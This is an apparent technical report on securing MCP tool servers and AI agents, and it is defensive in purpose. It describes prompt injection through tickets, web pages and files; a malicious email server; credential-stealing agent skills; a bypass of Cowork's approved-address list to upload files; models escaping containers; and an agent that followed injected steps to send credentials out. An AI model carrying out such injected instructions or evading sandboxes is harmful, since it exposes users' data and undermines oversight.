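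Under the revision, a client also can no longer resume a response after the connection breaks and has to send the request again under a new number. If the email tool had already sent its message, the customer might receive it twice, and a refund tool might pay twice. MCP does not require servers to recognise a repeated action, so developers should build this check into any tool whose effects they cannot easily undo.

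### From stolen sessions to misused handles

If a server treated a session identifier as proof of identity, anyone who stole or guessed it could act as the user. The July revision removes this identifier, but many servers still need to keep state between calls.

Suppose the support company has a tool that prepares a refund over several steps. The server creates a handle, such as a reference number for the unfinished refund, and returns it in the tool's result. The model includes the handle as an argument in its next call. The release candidate's announcement presents this as an improvement, because the model can see the handle and use it with several tools. But because the handle is in the model's context, injected text might get the model to disclose it.

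If the server accepts a handle from anyone who presents it, an employee at another company that uses the same service could still guess the next reference number and change a refund that isn't hers. Logging in with a valid token doesn't give her the right to change it.

The Model Context Protocol guidance describes the repair, which is to store each handle together with the user it belongs to:

1. The server verifies the token on every request and takes the user's identity from it.
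2. It looks up the unfinished refund under both that identity and the handle.
3. If the handle belongs to someone else, the server refuses the call.

The guidance recommends binding each handle to a verified user, so that a stolen handle is useless without that user's token. It also recommends long random handles, which are harder to guess, and expiry, which limits how long a handle is useful. A server without authentication can use only these last two, weaker measures, because it has no verified user to bind a handle to.

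Binding handles to a user does not stop a misled agent from misusing that user's own handles. If a staff member has two refunds in progress, injected text in one ticket could get the model to use the other refund's handle, and the server would still see the correct user. The company could prevent this by also binding each handle to a ticket.

### Encryption and signed messages

MCP relies on TLS to encrypt messages on the network, reveal any alteration and let the client verify the server's address. This protection covers one connection at a time, so if the company's gateway decrypts a request and forwards it over a second connection, the gateway can read and change the request. MCP also cannot confirm that a connection is encrypted.

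The NSA therefore recommends adding cryptographic signatures to sensitive messages. The sender uses a secret key to compute a signature from the message, and the recipient checks it with a matching key. Unlike TLS, the signature stays with the message through any gateway, so the recipient can detect changes made along the way. The NSA also wants messages to carry an expiry time and a marker against replay, in which an attacker resends a genuine message. A signed refund request could then work only once and only for a few minutes.

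Signatures do not hide a message's contents, so the company would still need TLS. They also require both sides to manage keys and agree on a format, which MCP does not define. A company that runs both the client and the server can arrange this for its refund tool, but doing so with hundreds of outside servers would be much harder. For most companies, requiring a login and encryption on every remote server is more urgent.

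Neither TLS nor a signature can make the text in a message safe. If ticket 512 contains an injected instruction, the ticket server can sign the ticket and send it over an encrypted connection, and the assistant will receive exactly what the customer wrote. A server that has proved its identity can also send a poisoned tool description.

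## What risks come with tool servers made by others?

The support company can use a login and an encrypted connection to confirm which server it has reached, but not whether the people behind it are careful or honest. The company wrote its own database server but got its email and translation servers from others, so part of its security depends on people it doesn't know.

### Malicious, flawed, compromised and abandoned servers

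A malicious server's code runs with whatever access the company gives it. Whoever wrote it intends harm and will never supply a genuine fix. The company's best defence is to check the publisher and the code before installing anything.

A flawed server has an honest author who made a mistake, such as letting text from a tool call run as a command on the computer. The flaw does no harm until an attacker finds a way to reach it, as happened with the web host Mittwald's MCP server. A company that uses a flawed server needs to hear about the flaw and install the fix quickly.

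A server becomes compromised when an attacker takes over an honest author's account or build system and publishes a harmful version under the trusted name. Checking the author's reputation doesn't help, because the reputation is genuine. The company needs a way to hold back new versions and go back to an earlier one. It also has to replace every password and key that the harmful version could read.

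The NSA warns that many popular MCP servers, including some that handle files, web browsers and development tools, no longer have active maintainers. An abandoned server may keep working for years, but nobody will fix the next flaw. A company that relies on one has to notice that it has been abandoned, then replace it or take over its maintenance.

These defences conflict when a new version comes out. Installing it immediately fixes known flaws sooner, but it also lets in a harmful release sooner.

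### How postmark-mcp turned malicious

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email. In September 2025 a developer with no connection to it copied the code of its official MCP server and published the copy as "postmark-mcp" on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. Postmark had not published its own server there. The first 15 versions of the copy worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled.

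Suppose the support company had used this package as its email tool. A staff member asks for a reply to a customer, the model produces a correct call, and she approves the message after the confirmation dialog shows the right recipient. The server then adds the hidden recipient. Injection-resistant models and classifiers would not have helped, because nothing misled the model. A stored hash of the tool's description would still have matched, since only the code had changed. A rule against unfamiliar network destinations might also have missed the copies, since they probably left through Postmark's own service along with the originals.

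Koi, the security company that discovered the change, said developers had trusted the tool for months, but other accounts give a much shorter history. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the harmful version on 17 September. If those dates are right, the developer released the long run of clean versions within two days, and a high version number is poor evidence of a track record.

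The amount of stolen email is also uncertain. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that a fifth were in active use and estimated that about 300 organisations were affected, which it admitted was a guess. Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* gives 1,643 downloads in total, some of which may have been downloads of clean versions or automated copies.

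After Koi contacted him, the developer deleted the package from npm. This stopped new installations but left existing copies running. Postmark told users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any credentials they had sent by email.

### Agent skills and the campaigns of 2026

In 2026 attackers used the same kind of supply route on a much larger scale with agent skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions for an agent, often with scripts for it to run. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and several dozen agent products now support it. Li and colleagues report that community marketplaces offer hundreds of thousands of skills and that the major marketplaces require no security review.

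In a reported February 2026 campaign, attackers used at least 1,184 skills in one large marketplace to deliver software that steals credentials. Another campaign ran throughout July, reaching more than 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it. It collected cloud credentials and login keys from developers' computers and from the automated systems that build their software. Some of those installations were probably automated repeats, but the campaign was clearly far larger than the postmark-mcp incident.

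Li and colleagues cite a January 2026 scan of 42,447 skills that found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them. The scan covered injected instructions, data theft, excessive privileges and supply-chain risks. Its results are hard to compare with those from scans of MCP servers, because a skill consists largely of instructions to a model, and a scanner has to judge which are improper.

That mixture also makes skills harder to defend than servers. An agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions, so harmful instructions don't stand out. Skills don't have to declare which files or network addresses they need, so a reviewer can't check their behaviour against a stated limit. A single approval can also last indefinitely. In December 2025, researchers showed that a skill could use permissions a user had granted once to run ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment.

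What a skill can access depends heavily on where it runs. On Anthropic's API it runs in a sandbox, but in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the same skill could use all of the user's access. Claude Code has since added optional isolation. Skills delivered through an MCP server need the same caution as any other outside code.

### How common are flawed servers?

Hasan and colleagues carried out an early large study of open-source servers in 2025, mainly using automated analysis of source code. According to Huang and colleagues, the study found ordinary security flaws in 7.2% of the 1,899 servers and signs of tool poisoning in 5.5%. The tool poisoning figure depends heavily on the scanner's accuracy. Shaikh and Montaruli's simple scanner wrongly flagged about 7% of harmless tool descriptions, and at that rate false alarms alone could outnumber the poisoning findings Hasan and colleagues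 reported.

The most detailed census, *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), collected the whole public MCP registry in August 2026, with 21,643 servers and 72,606 published versions. Kraishan obtained source code for 14,353 of the servers and searched it for eight kinds of weakness using 31 text patterns. The search flagged 15.2% of these servers for at least one weakness and 11.1% for a serious one.

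Kraishan then checked 294 of the findings by hand, 42 for each of seven kinds of weakness. Only 165 of them (56%) were genuine.

| Weakness | Genuine, out of 42 flagged |
|---|---|
| Outside software included without a fixed version | 39 |
| A caller's token forwarded to another service | 33 |
| Network access without a login | 30 |
| Web addresses fetched without checks | 30 |
| Passwords or keys handled carelessly | 16 |
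| Broader access than the task needs | 10 |
| Input that can run commands | 7 |

The patterns detected mistakes well when they were visible in a line or two of code, but badly when they depended on what the program later did with a value. A company using a scanner like this one should expect about five false "command injection" warnings for every real flaw. The hand-checked sample did not include tool poisoning.

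After correction for false alarms, about 7.6% of the servers had a serious weakness. This is close to Hasan and colleagues' 7.2%, but the two figures describe different problems. Most of Kraishan's serious findings were servers that anyone on the network could use without a login. Kraishan treats the corrected figures as lower bounds because 2 of 120 unflagged files also contained a flaw. One person made all the judgements, and Kraishan did not run any of the servers to test whether an attacker could use a flaw.

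*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examines 53 previously reported vulnerabilities in 45 servers, collected from public vulnerability records and the repositories of 100 servers. In a taint-style vulnerability, untrusted input reaches a dangerous operation, such as a system command, without a proper check. Reported flaws are less likely to be false alarms than a scanner's findings, but they can't show how common flaws are, because some servers attract far more scrutiny than others.

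Popularity is a poor guide to a server's safety. In Kraishan's data, a project's number of GitHub stars had almost no direct correlation with its number of findings. After adjusting for code size, age and other factors, more popular servers had somewhat lower odds of a serious finding. Recent maintenance was also a weak signal, although it still matters to a company that will need fixes later.

Outdated listings are also common. Of the 17,190 servers that gave a usable GitHub address, 2,548 (about 15%) pointed to a repository that no longer existed or was no longer public. Kraishan also cites Guo and colleagues, who studied six other marketplaces and judged more than half of the listed projects invalid or of low value.

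### Servers that change under the same name

Kraishan compared successive published versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one. About half (51.1%) had changed their description, software packages or network address. In 40.6%, the meaning or destination had changed while the identifiers stayed the same. Most of these changes are probably harmless, since a rewritten description counts as one.

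Changes of address deserve more attention. Kraishan found 370 servers (4.2%) that had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping their registry name. Many developers may have just changed hosting companies, but someone who bought or stole the name could make the same change. MCP does not notify existing users of the change. The registry also holds no record of the tools, so comparing registry entries cannot reveal a changed tool description.

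Servers with silent changes had nearly three times the odds of a serious finding, but that doesn't show that the changes caused the weaknesses. Large, busy projects may have both more versions to compare and more code that a pattern can match.

### The OX Security dispute

In April 2026 the security company OX Security argued in *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* that the protocol itself has a dangerous design. The argument concerns the command in a host's configuration that starts a stdio server. MCP's development kits pass that command to the operating system and then try to connect to the program as an MCP server. If the program isn't an MCP server, the connection fails, but the command has already run.

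Running a command from the configuration is harmless when only the computer's owner can edit the configuration, since she could run the command anyway, but it becomes a vulnerability when an outsider can make changes. *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (bdtechtalks) describes two ways an outsider could do so. More than 915 installations of Langflow, an application for building agents, were reachable on the internet, and an outsider could set the command without logging in. In the code editor Windsurf, hidden text on a web page could lead the assistant to change its own configuration, and the editor ran the new command without asking the user. OX Security also ran commands on six live commercial platforms.

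OX Security called this a design flaw because every developer who uses the official kits inherits it. It proposed four changes:

- Applications would start only servers defined in advance in a fixed list.
- The kits would block high-risk commands by default.
- Developers would have to switch on a clearly labelled dangerous mode before using commands that can vary.
- Marketplaces would require a signed security statement from a verified developer.

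Anthropic declined to change the protocol, replying that "we believe that this design does represent a secure default" (quoted in flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*). The Model Context Protocol security policy explains that a server the user has chosen to run can already execute code on her computer, so the kit cannot protect her from it. The policy also states that the stdio transport is not a sandbox. On this view, the application's developer must make sure that no untrusted person can set the command. LangChain gave a similar answer, while the makers of Cursor pointed out that users must approve changes to the configuration file.

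Smimite reaches the same conclusion from the list of affected products. All of them were hosts or similar applications that let outside input reach the launch settings, and the official Python kit was not among them. This locates the individual bugs but doesn't explain why so many developers made the same mistake. The Hacker News (2026) lists five earlier vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause, including the one in MCP Inspector. A safer default in the kits would probably have prevented some of them.

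The case of Flowise, another application for building agents, supports part of each side's argument. Its developers did what Anthropic expects of them by allowing only certain commands and removing special characters, but OX Security got past the filter by using an option of an allowed command. Leaving validation to each developer is therefore risky, but a list of approved commands in the official kits could fail in the same way. OX Security's proposal for a fixed list of servers is stronger, provided the list also fixes each server's whole command, including its options.

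OX Security's estimates of 150 million downloads and "up to 200,000" servers call for caution. They include software that contains the feature, whether or not an outsider can reach it, and the company sells a product that detects this pattern. Its demonstrations on live platforms and the flaws it found in individual products are better evidence. Only three of the ten affected products it listed in April had a patch.

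Official Model Context Protocol guidance still describes stdio as "not inherently vulnerable", but recommends that hosts warn users about dangerous commands and start local servers in a sandbox with little access. A company that builds its own agent therefore has to validate the configuration itself, whether or not stdio is vulnerable. The simplest way is to let staff choose from named servers and store each server's full command in a file that neither they nor the agent can edit.

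### What registries and reviewed lists can establish

A registry, like an app store, lets a host find a server by name, but a listing does not mean anyone has examined the code. OX Security tested this by submitting a harmless demonstration entry to 11 MCP marketplaces. Nine published it, GitHub rejected it, and Cline did not respond. MCP's public registry also lets anyone publish, and Kraishan found that it largely lacks the signing and automated malware checks that older package registries have developed. The MCP project now has groups working on proof of origin and on rules for admitting servers to the registry.

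A company can keep its own allowlist of servers it has reviewed and permits. The NSA advises giving MCP servers, especially new ones, an organisation's strictest code review. The first check is often quick. To check whether Postmark had published postmark-mcp, a reviewer could have looked at Postmark's documentation, found no such package, and rejected it without reading any code.

The review has to cover each version of a server as well as its name. Someone reviewing the code of postmark-mcp 1.0.15 would have found nothing wrong, but comparing it with 1.0.16 would have shown a single new line that added a recipient to every email. A company with many servers may still struggle to compare every update, and a skilled attacker would try to make the harmful change look ordinary.

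### Pinning a version without missing repairs

Pinning a version means installing one exact release and not updating until someone approves the next. A user who had pinned postmark-mcp at 1.0.15 would not have received the harmful line. Pinning protects against a malicious update from the author or from someone who has taken over the author's account, but it doesn't help if the pinned version was already harmful.

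A pinned server may also include other people's software. If its list of components specifies "the latest version" of a library, a fresh installation can bring in new code even though the server's version number hasn't changed. A lock file prevents this by recording the exact version of every component.

Remote servers are harder to control because their operator can change the code without publishing a release. The company can pin the server's address and the definitions of its tools, but it still has to trust the operator with everything it sends. The NSA therefore recommends running servers locally where possible, and always preferring a local server for private data. A local server can run on the company's own infrastructure, so following this advice doesn't require running a stranger's code on an employee's laptop.

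Pinning leaves known flaws in place. One compromise is to delay ordinary updates but review and install security fixes at once. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a public record of the malicious package, appeared on 26 September, nine days after the harmful release. A company that waited two weeks before each ordinary update, and checked such records first, would have avoided that release. Waiting works only if someone else discovers the problem in time. An attacker can also label a harmful release as an urgent fix, so the changes in urgent updates need review too.

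### What a signature proves

A publisher signs a package with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone who held the secret key signed the package and that nobody has changed it since. If the company knows whose key it is, the signature proves who published the code, but it does not show that the code is safe.

The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed every version with his own key, and the harmful version, 1.0.16, would have passed the check just as 1.0.15 did. Only someone who expected Postmark's key would have noticed that the signature came from a different one. Signatures do stop an outsider who lacks the author's key from replacing a package on a download site, but an attacker who has stolen the key can give a harmful version a valid signature.

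A provenance record adds a signed statement of which source code and build system produced the package, so a reviewer can confirm that the installed program came from the public code she read. This would help when an attacker uploads an altered package from a stolen account but cannot change the source repository. It would not catch an honest author's mistake, because the package would still have a valid signature and provenance record.

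### Software inventories

When a flaw or a malicious release becomes public, a company has to find out whether it is affected. If it keeps a software bill of materials for each server, listing the server's components and their versions, it can search for a malicious release such as postmark-mcp 1.0.16 instead of asking every employee. These lists can also show which servers depend on a vulnerable library and which have not had a release for a long time. They don't prevent the first infection, and they may never include a server that an employee installs privately.

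An ordinary bill of materials also leaves out what an agent can do with a server. Hao and Tan propose a version for MCP that adds each tool's description and inputs, which inputs are high-risk, and whether the server validates inputs and keeps logs. A reviewer could then see that the email tool accepts any recipient, even if all its components are up to date. When Hao and Tan strengthened a set of test servers, the number of problems in these records fell from 27 to 16.

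Hao and Tan could trace some problems only through logs of what the agent did, because the static records didn't show them. These included private text passing from one tool to another and instructions in an image changing a later call. The support company's inventory might list a ticket tool and an email tool with no known flaws, while the agent copies one customer's details from a ticket into an email to someone else.

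## What limits the damage when the model is misled?

Even if all its servers are honest and up to date, the support company can lose customer data when someone misleads the model. Training and classifiers make this less likely but won't prevent every case, so the company also needs controls that still work when the model follows an attacker's instructions.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher persuaded an employee to run a prompt in Claude Code. The prompt read like routine setup work, but one step told the agent to send cloud credentials to an outside address, and the agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from the user, a classifier that compared the agent's actions with the user's wishes would not have flagged the transfer. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's access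 to files and the network could have stopped the theft.

### Sandboxes, and why a container is a weak one

The operating system can enforce a sandbox's limits on every command an agent runs, whatever the model is trying to do. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands change files only in the project folder and blocks network access by default. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that each limit depends on the other. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out any secret it can read, and an agent that can change any file could break out of the sandbox and regain network access.

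A secret is safest if it never enters the sandbox. In the web version of Claude Code, a proxy outside the sandbox holds the user's code-repository credential. The proxy adds the credential to a request only after checking that the agent is sending its changes to the agreed place.

Developers often run MCP servers in containers, which give each program its own view of files and processes. An ordinary container still shares the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a kernel flaw or a careless setting can let a program escape. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) found that leading models could reliably escape containers with common misconfigurations and sometimes succeeded on harder tasks. The Coalition for Secure AI advises against relying on containers as a strong boundary. It suggests adding gVisor, which puts a second kernel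 between the program and the host's, or Kata Containers, which gives each container a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

A sandbox restricts only the code inside it. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs the agent's code in a virtual machine. Anthropic moved local MCP servers out of that machine because they were harder to audit there and some needed to reach other programs on the computer, such as databases. A local server connected to Cowork therefore has the same access as any other software the user installs. A company that buys a sandboxed agent should ask whether the sandbox also covers the MCP servers. If it doesn't, the company can isolate each tool separately, as the NSA recommends.

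Neither narrow permissions nor a perfect sandbox can prevent misuse of the access a tool needs, such as the email server's connection to the email provider.

### How an approved address received stolen files

Egress controls usually consist of a list of approved destinations and a proxy that blocks all others. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, January 2026) reports that the security company PromptArmor found a way around Cowork's list.

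Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's service to function, so that address was on the proxy's list of approved destinations. The service also stores files for anyone with an account. In the attack, a malicious file in the user's folder contained instructions and a key to the attacker's account, and the agent uploaded the user's other files to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was approved.

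Anthropic fixed this with a second proxy inside the virtual machine. It forwards requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the session token issued to that machine, so the attacker's key no longer works. Anthropic now thinks of approving a domain as permitting the use of every function available there.

The support company has the same problem with any service that accepts data for many customers, such as a file-sharing site. The NSA recommends that an outgoing proxy approve specific web addresses and access methods, which is narrower than approving a whole domain. The company could also require requests to use its own account's credential, as Anthropic did. Neither step makes email safe, because the email tool's purpose is to send information to other people. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a sandbox permits outgoing email, a misled agent can put private data in a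 plausible message. Preventing that requires checking the recipient and the contents.

### Rules that check each call

A per-call policy is code that checks every tool call the model proposes before the call runs. In *LivePI* (2026), the policy can allow a call, block it or send it to a person, based on the call's arguments and whether the session has already read untrusted data. The support company could write a rule that allows an email only if the recipient is the customer who filed the current ticket, and injected text could not override that rule because ordinary code enforces it.

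In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote policies in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. They tested five models on a customer-service benchmark. Unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that violated the policy, and guarded agents made none. When the guard's feedback included the broken rule and a hint, the share of tasks completed did not change significantly.

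The proof guarantees only that the guard enforces the policy as written. An attack can still succeed through a call that the policy allows, and some rules depend on information the guard never receives. For example, the rule checker in *TACT-Bench* (2026) has access to the proposed call and the database but not the conversation, so it could not enforce a rule that the assistant may cancel an order only after the customer has confirmed.

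Rules can also be too strict. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a strict list of approved payees on simulated banking tasks, and the list blocked a legitimate payment to a new payee. Neither model in the test fell for any of the attacks without the list, so in this test the list reduced the number of completed tasks without preventing any successful attacks.

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) applies rules when a company first admits a tool and again before each call. For admission, the system compares a tool's description with its behaviour in test runs. Ravindran and Deochake tested this on eight harmless tools and eight malicious ones that kept the descriptions of the honest tools they imitated. At its best setting, the system rejected six malicious tools and no harmless ones, but it restricted all eight harmless tools. Adding source code analysis caught a seventh malicious tool but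 also caused the system to reject two harmless ones, because legitimate administrative tools also have powerful abilities.

ToolGuardian's rules for checking each call before it runs gave the right answer in all 20 test scenarios. This is weak evidence because the researchers designed the scenarios and the rules together. A more informative test removed the rules about combinations of calls. The system still judged each individual call correctly but wrongly allowed four of the eight multi-step scenarios. In one example, an agent reads database records and then updates a project on GitHub. Each call is acceptable alone, but together they can send private records to an outside service.

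Running ToolGuardian's logical rules took negligible time. A version in which a language model applied the rules used about 3,300 tokens per decision. Ravindran and Deochake tested only the decisions, not a working agent, so they have no figures for attack success or completed tasks.

### CaMeL plans before it reads

Per-call rules check an action after the model has chosen it. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, keeps untrusted text from influencing the choice. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) traces CaMeL's basic structure to Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent's work between two models.

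A privileged model receives the user's request but no untrusted text. It writes the plan as a short program that sets out which tools to call and in what order. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text. The program uses it like a function that extracts one piece of information, such as a date. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

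This division protects the choice of actions but not the data those actions use. An attacker who cannot add a payment to the plan might still change the account number in a payment the user wanted. CaMeL therefore has the interpreter label every value with its source and who may read it. Before each call, a policy checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

Suppose ticket 512 contains a hidden instruction to email another customer's record to an outside address. With CaMeL, the support assistant would handle the ticket like this:

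1. The staff member asks for an answer to ticket 512. The privileged model plans to read the ticket, look up the customer who filed it, find out what she wants to know, draft a reply and email it to the address on her account.
2. The interpreter fetches the ticket and labels its text as coming from a customer. It labels her record as company data that staff and this customer may read.
3. The quarantined model reads the ticket, including the hidden instruction. It has no tools to carry the instruction out, so it can only return an answer, such as "refund status".
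4. The quarantined model drafts a reply from that answer and the record. The interpreter gives the draft the labels of everything that went into it.
5. The policy confirms that the email address came from the customer's account and that she may read everything in the draft. The interpreter then sends the email.

If the plan had taken the address from the ticket, the address would have carried the customer's label, and the policy could have blocked the call.

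The hidden instruction can still affect what the quarantined model writes. The model might draft an email that promises a refund, and the labels would allow it because it contains only this customer's data. CaMeL also trusts the user's request, so a malicious prompt that an employee pastes in, as in Anthropic's exercise, would shape the plan. A poisoned tool description could probably shape it too, since the privileged model needs to know what each tool does.

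CaMeL suits work that someone can plan in advance. If the staff member says "do whatever this customer asks", the privileged model cannot determine the steps without reading the ticket. It could plan separate branches for refunds, address changes and lost parcels, and pass everything else to a person, but anticipating each branch takes work.

CaMeL checks each call only when the plan reaches it, so a long task can fail at the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, examines every path through the plan before any tool runs. It can enforce rules about the whole task, such as that every open ticket must eventually be closed. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends that path to the privileged model, which revises the plan. CaMeLoT simplifies loops to keep the check manageable, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

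### Security against completed tasks

Researchers often test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated banking, travel and office work while some of the text it reads contains injections. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that CaMeL eliminated nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while task performance remained comparable.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), an outside test, was less favourable. It evaluated ten defences against attacks that a language model rewrote over six rounds, with only each version's success or failure as feedback. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also caused the largest loss of completed tasks on four of the five models. Defences that screen text did worse against the rewritten attacks. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the classifier PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let 28.0% of the rewritten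 ones succeed.

AutoDojo also covered three newer designs that restrict actions. Progent limits the agent to tool calls that follow from the user's request. DRIFT does something similar but also uses a language model to look for conflicting instructions, and attackers can try to mislead that model. ROPE allows a sensitive argument only if its value traces back to the user. Progent and ROPE each reduced completed tasks by at most 7 percentage points. Four of AutoDojo's six authors also worked on ROPE, so ROPE's good result needs confirmation from another group.

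The precision of the user's request also matters. In Ma, Li and colleagues' test, fixed attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside text, and at most 63.9% of the time when the request was more specific. The defences Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the rate at or below 11% for every kind of request, partly because Progent and DRIFT often permitted only reading when the request was vague. With read-only access, an assistant told to "handle the queue" would be safe but could do little.

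Other recent systems extend CaMeL's use of labels. *SPA* (2026) plans first and refuses any plan that would put untrusted data into a sensitive argument. *APPA* (2026) also restricts where data may flow, but when it blocks a step, it gives the agent a permitted way to continue. The table compares results with and without each defence. It includes the call checker from *The Same Zero* (2026) and AgentDojo's tool filter, which that paper also tested.

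| Defence | Test | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEANGUARD (Sankar and colleagues) | DTap, direct injections | 57.9% → 5.9% | No change in telecom |
| Call checker (*The Same Zero*) | AgentDojo, banking | 4.3% → 0.5% | 86.6% → 79.7% |
| Tool filter (*The Same Zero*) | AgentDojo, banking | 4.3% → 0% | 86.6% → 25.0% |
| Payee list (*aiAuthZ*) | AgentDojo, banking, 20 cases | 0% → 0% | 100% → 80% |
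| Progent (Ma, Li and colleagues) | AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% → 7.7% | Down by up to 7 points |
| DRIFT (Ma, Li and colleagues) | AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% → 6.4% | Down by 18 points |
| Data labels (*SPA*) | AgentDojo | 0.4% → 0% | 53.0% → 29.0% |
| Data labels with recovery (*APPA*) | AgentThreatBench | 30.0–39.5% → 0% | 90.0–92.5% → 64.2–76.7% |

A zero in the table means little unless the agent can still do its job. The tool filter stopped every attack but also prevented most of the work. SPA's labels stopped the four attacks, out of 949, that had still succeeded, but cut completed tasks by nearly half. LEANGUARD's result was unchanged because the tasks never required changing any data, so its guard had little to block. *The Same Zero* found that its checker's advantage in banking tasks did not carry over to travel, office or chat tasks.

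Labels block so much partly because they spread. If the assistant reads ten tickets and then writes a summary, a cautious system gives the summary the labels of all ten, even if only one affected the text. *Sightline* (2026), which calls this label creep, estimates which inputs influenced an output and drops the labels of the others. In an AgentDojo test, it removed more unnecessary labels than any of seven alternatives and kept the labels on almost all the data behind attacks. These estimates can be wrong, so the system loses some of the certainty that labels provide. APPA's approach avoids this loss. Without APPA's suggested ways to continue, one agent completed only 35.0% of the tasks in a second benchmark but still suffered no successful attacks.

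### What people approve

Asking a person for approval limits the damage only if they refuse dangerous calls. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from about 93% in the company's earlier accounts. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless.

Better evidence comes from a controlled study in which Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding exercise. One approval prompt in each session was replaced with one for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier that Anthropic uses in place of manual approval blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed,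 so combining the two would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the outcome. Anthropic also published the study to justify making the classifier the default. Its earlier figures, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, are less favourable. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, often because it mistook something the user had said for permission. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

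*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) assumes in its simulation that a reviewer who sees no harmless prompts catches 90% of forbidden calls on the first attempt. Frequent harmless prompts lower this rate, but never below 27%. Anthropic's testers did worse than that even at the start of their sessions, so the simulation probably overstates how much approval helps.

### Which calls deserve a prompt

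A company can reserve approval prompts for calls that are hard to undo or that send data outside the company. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* rates the severity of each tool, with 3 for writing a file, 5 for sending an email and 10 for sending out confidential data. A call normally needs approval at 8 or above, but the threshold drops to 3 once the agent has read untrusted data.

This would work badly at the support desk. The assistant reads a customer's ticket in every session, so every email would need approval, and staff would soon approve the prompts without reading them. The company could instead let the assistant email the address on the customer's account without approval, and require approval only for emails to a new recipient or refunds above a set amount.

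People seem to pay more attention to whole plans than to individual requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of the plan rejections probably have nothing to do with security, but they suggest that users read the plans. A system like CaMeL could therefore show the staff member its plan before any model has read the ticket.

An approval prompt also has to show what the call will do. The staff member has more reason to stop at "Send this customer's order history to an address that is not on her account?" than at "Allow the email tool?" The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that prompts make the implications of a request clear. The host should work out those implications from the call and the company's records, because a misled model could describe a harmful call as routine. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from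 its classifier for the same reason.

Even an accurate approval prompt covers only the call that the host can see. The staff member would have approved the right recipient, and postmark-mcp would then have added a hidden one. The prompt must also appear before the agent acts. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in which Claude Code acted on material in a project folder before the user had said whether she trusted it. Anthropic fixed them by making the program wait for her answer.

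Users can also turn off confirmation prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. If a company considers that risk unacceptable, the Coalition for Secure AI suggests locking the setting so that ordinary users cannot change it. The server can also ask for confirmation itself, using MCP's elicitation feature.

### Comparing the controls

| Control | What it stops | What work it blocks | What it assumes |
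|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Access to files, programs and networks outside it | Tasks that need those files or programs | The boundary has no serious flaw and covers the tool servers |
| Egress control | Data going to unapproved destinations | Use of new sites and services | An attacker cannot collect data at an approved destination |
| Per-call rules | Calls that break a written rule | Unusual but legitimate calls | The rules are right, and the checker sees what it needs |
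| Planning before reading, with labels | Outside text choosing actions or redirecting data | Tasks whose steps depend on that text | The user's request, tool descriptions and labels are sound |
| Human approval | Harmful calls that the person recognises | Work that runs unattended | The prompt is accurate, and someone reads it |

A false promise of a refund, sent to the customer who filed ticket 512, could get past the first four controls. The email goes to an approved service and the right person, it contains only that customer's data, and the plan called for a reply. A staff member who reads the draft could catch the false promise, and is more likely to do so if the other controls have reduced the number of routine prompts that day by dozens.

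## How can defences be ranked for a particular deployment?

The support company can't introduce sandboxes, egress controls, per-call rules and approval prompts all at once, so it has to decide which to build first. Researchers have published risk scores, lists of threats and counts of what each defence covers, but none of these gives the order in which the company should build its defences.

### Why a list of threats is not an order of work

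*MCP-38* divides threats to MCP systems into 38 categories. It includes a category only if someone has carried out the attack, in a laboratory or against a real system, and it groups the categories by the kind of repair each needs. A company can use the list to check for threats it has overlooked. But knowing that an attack is possible is little help in estimating how often it will happen or how much it would cost.

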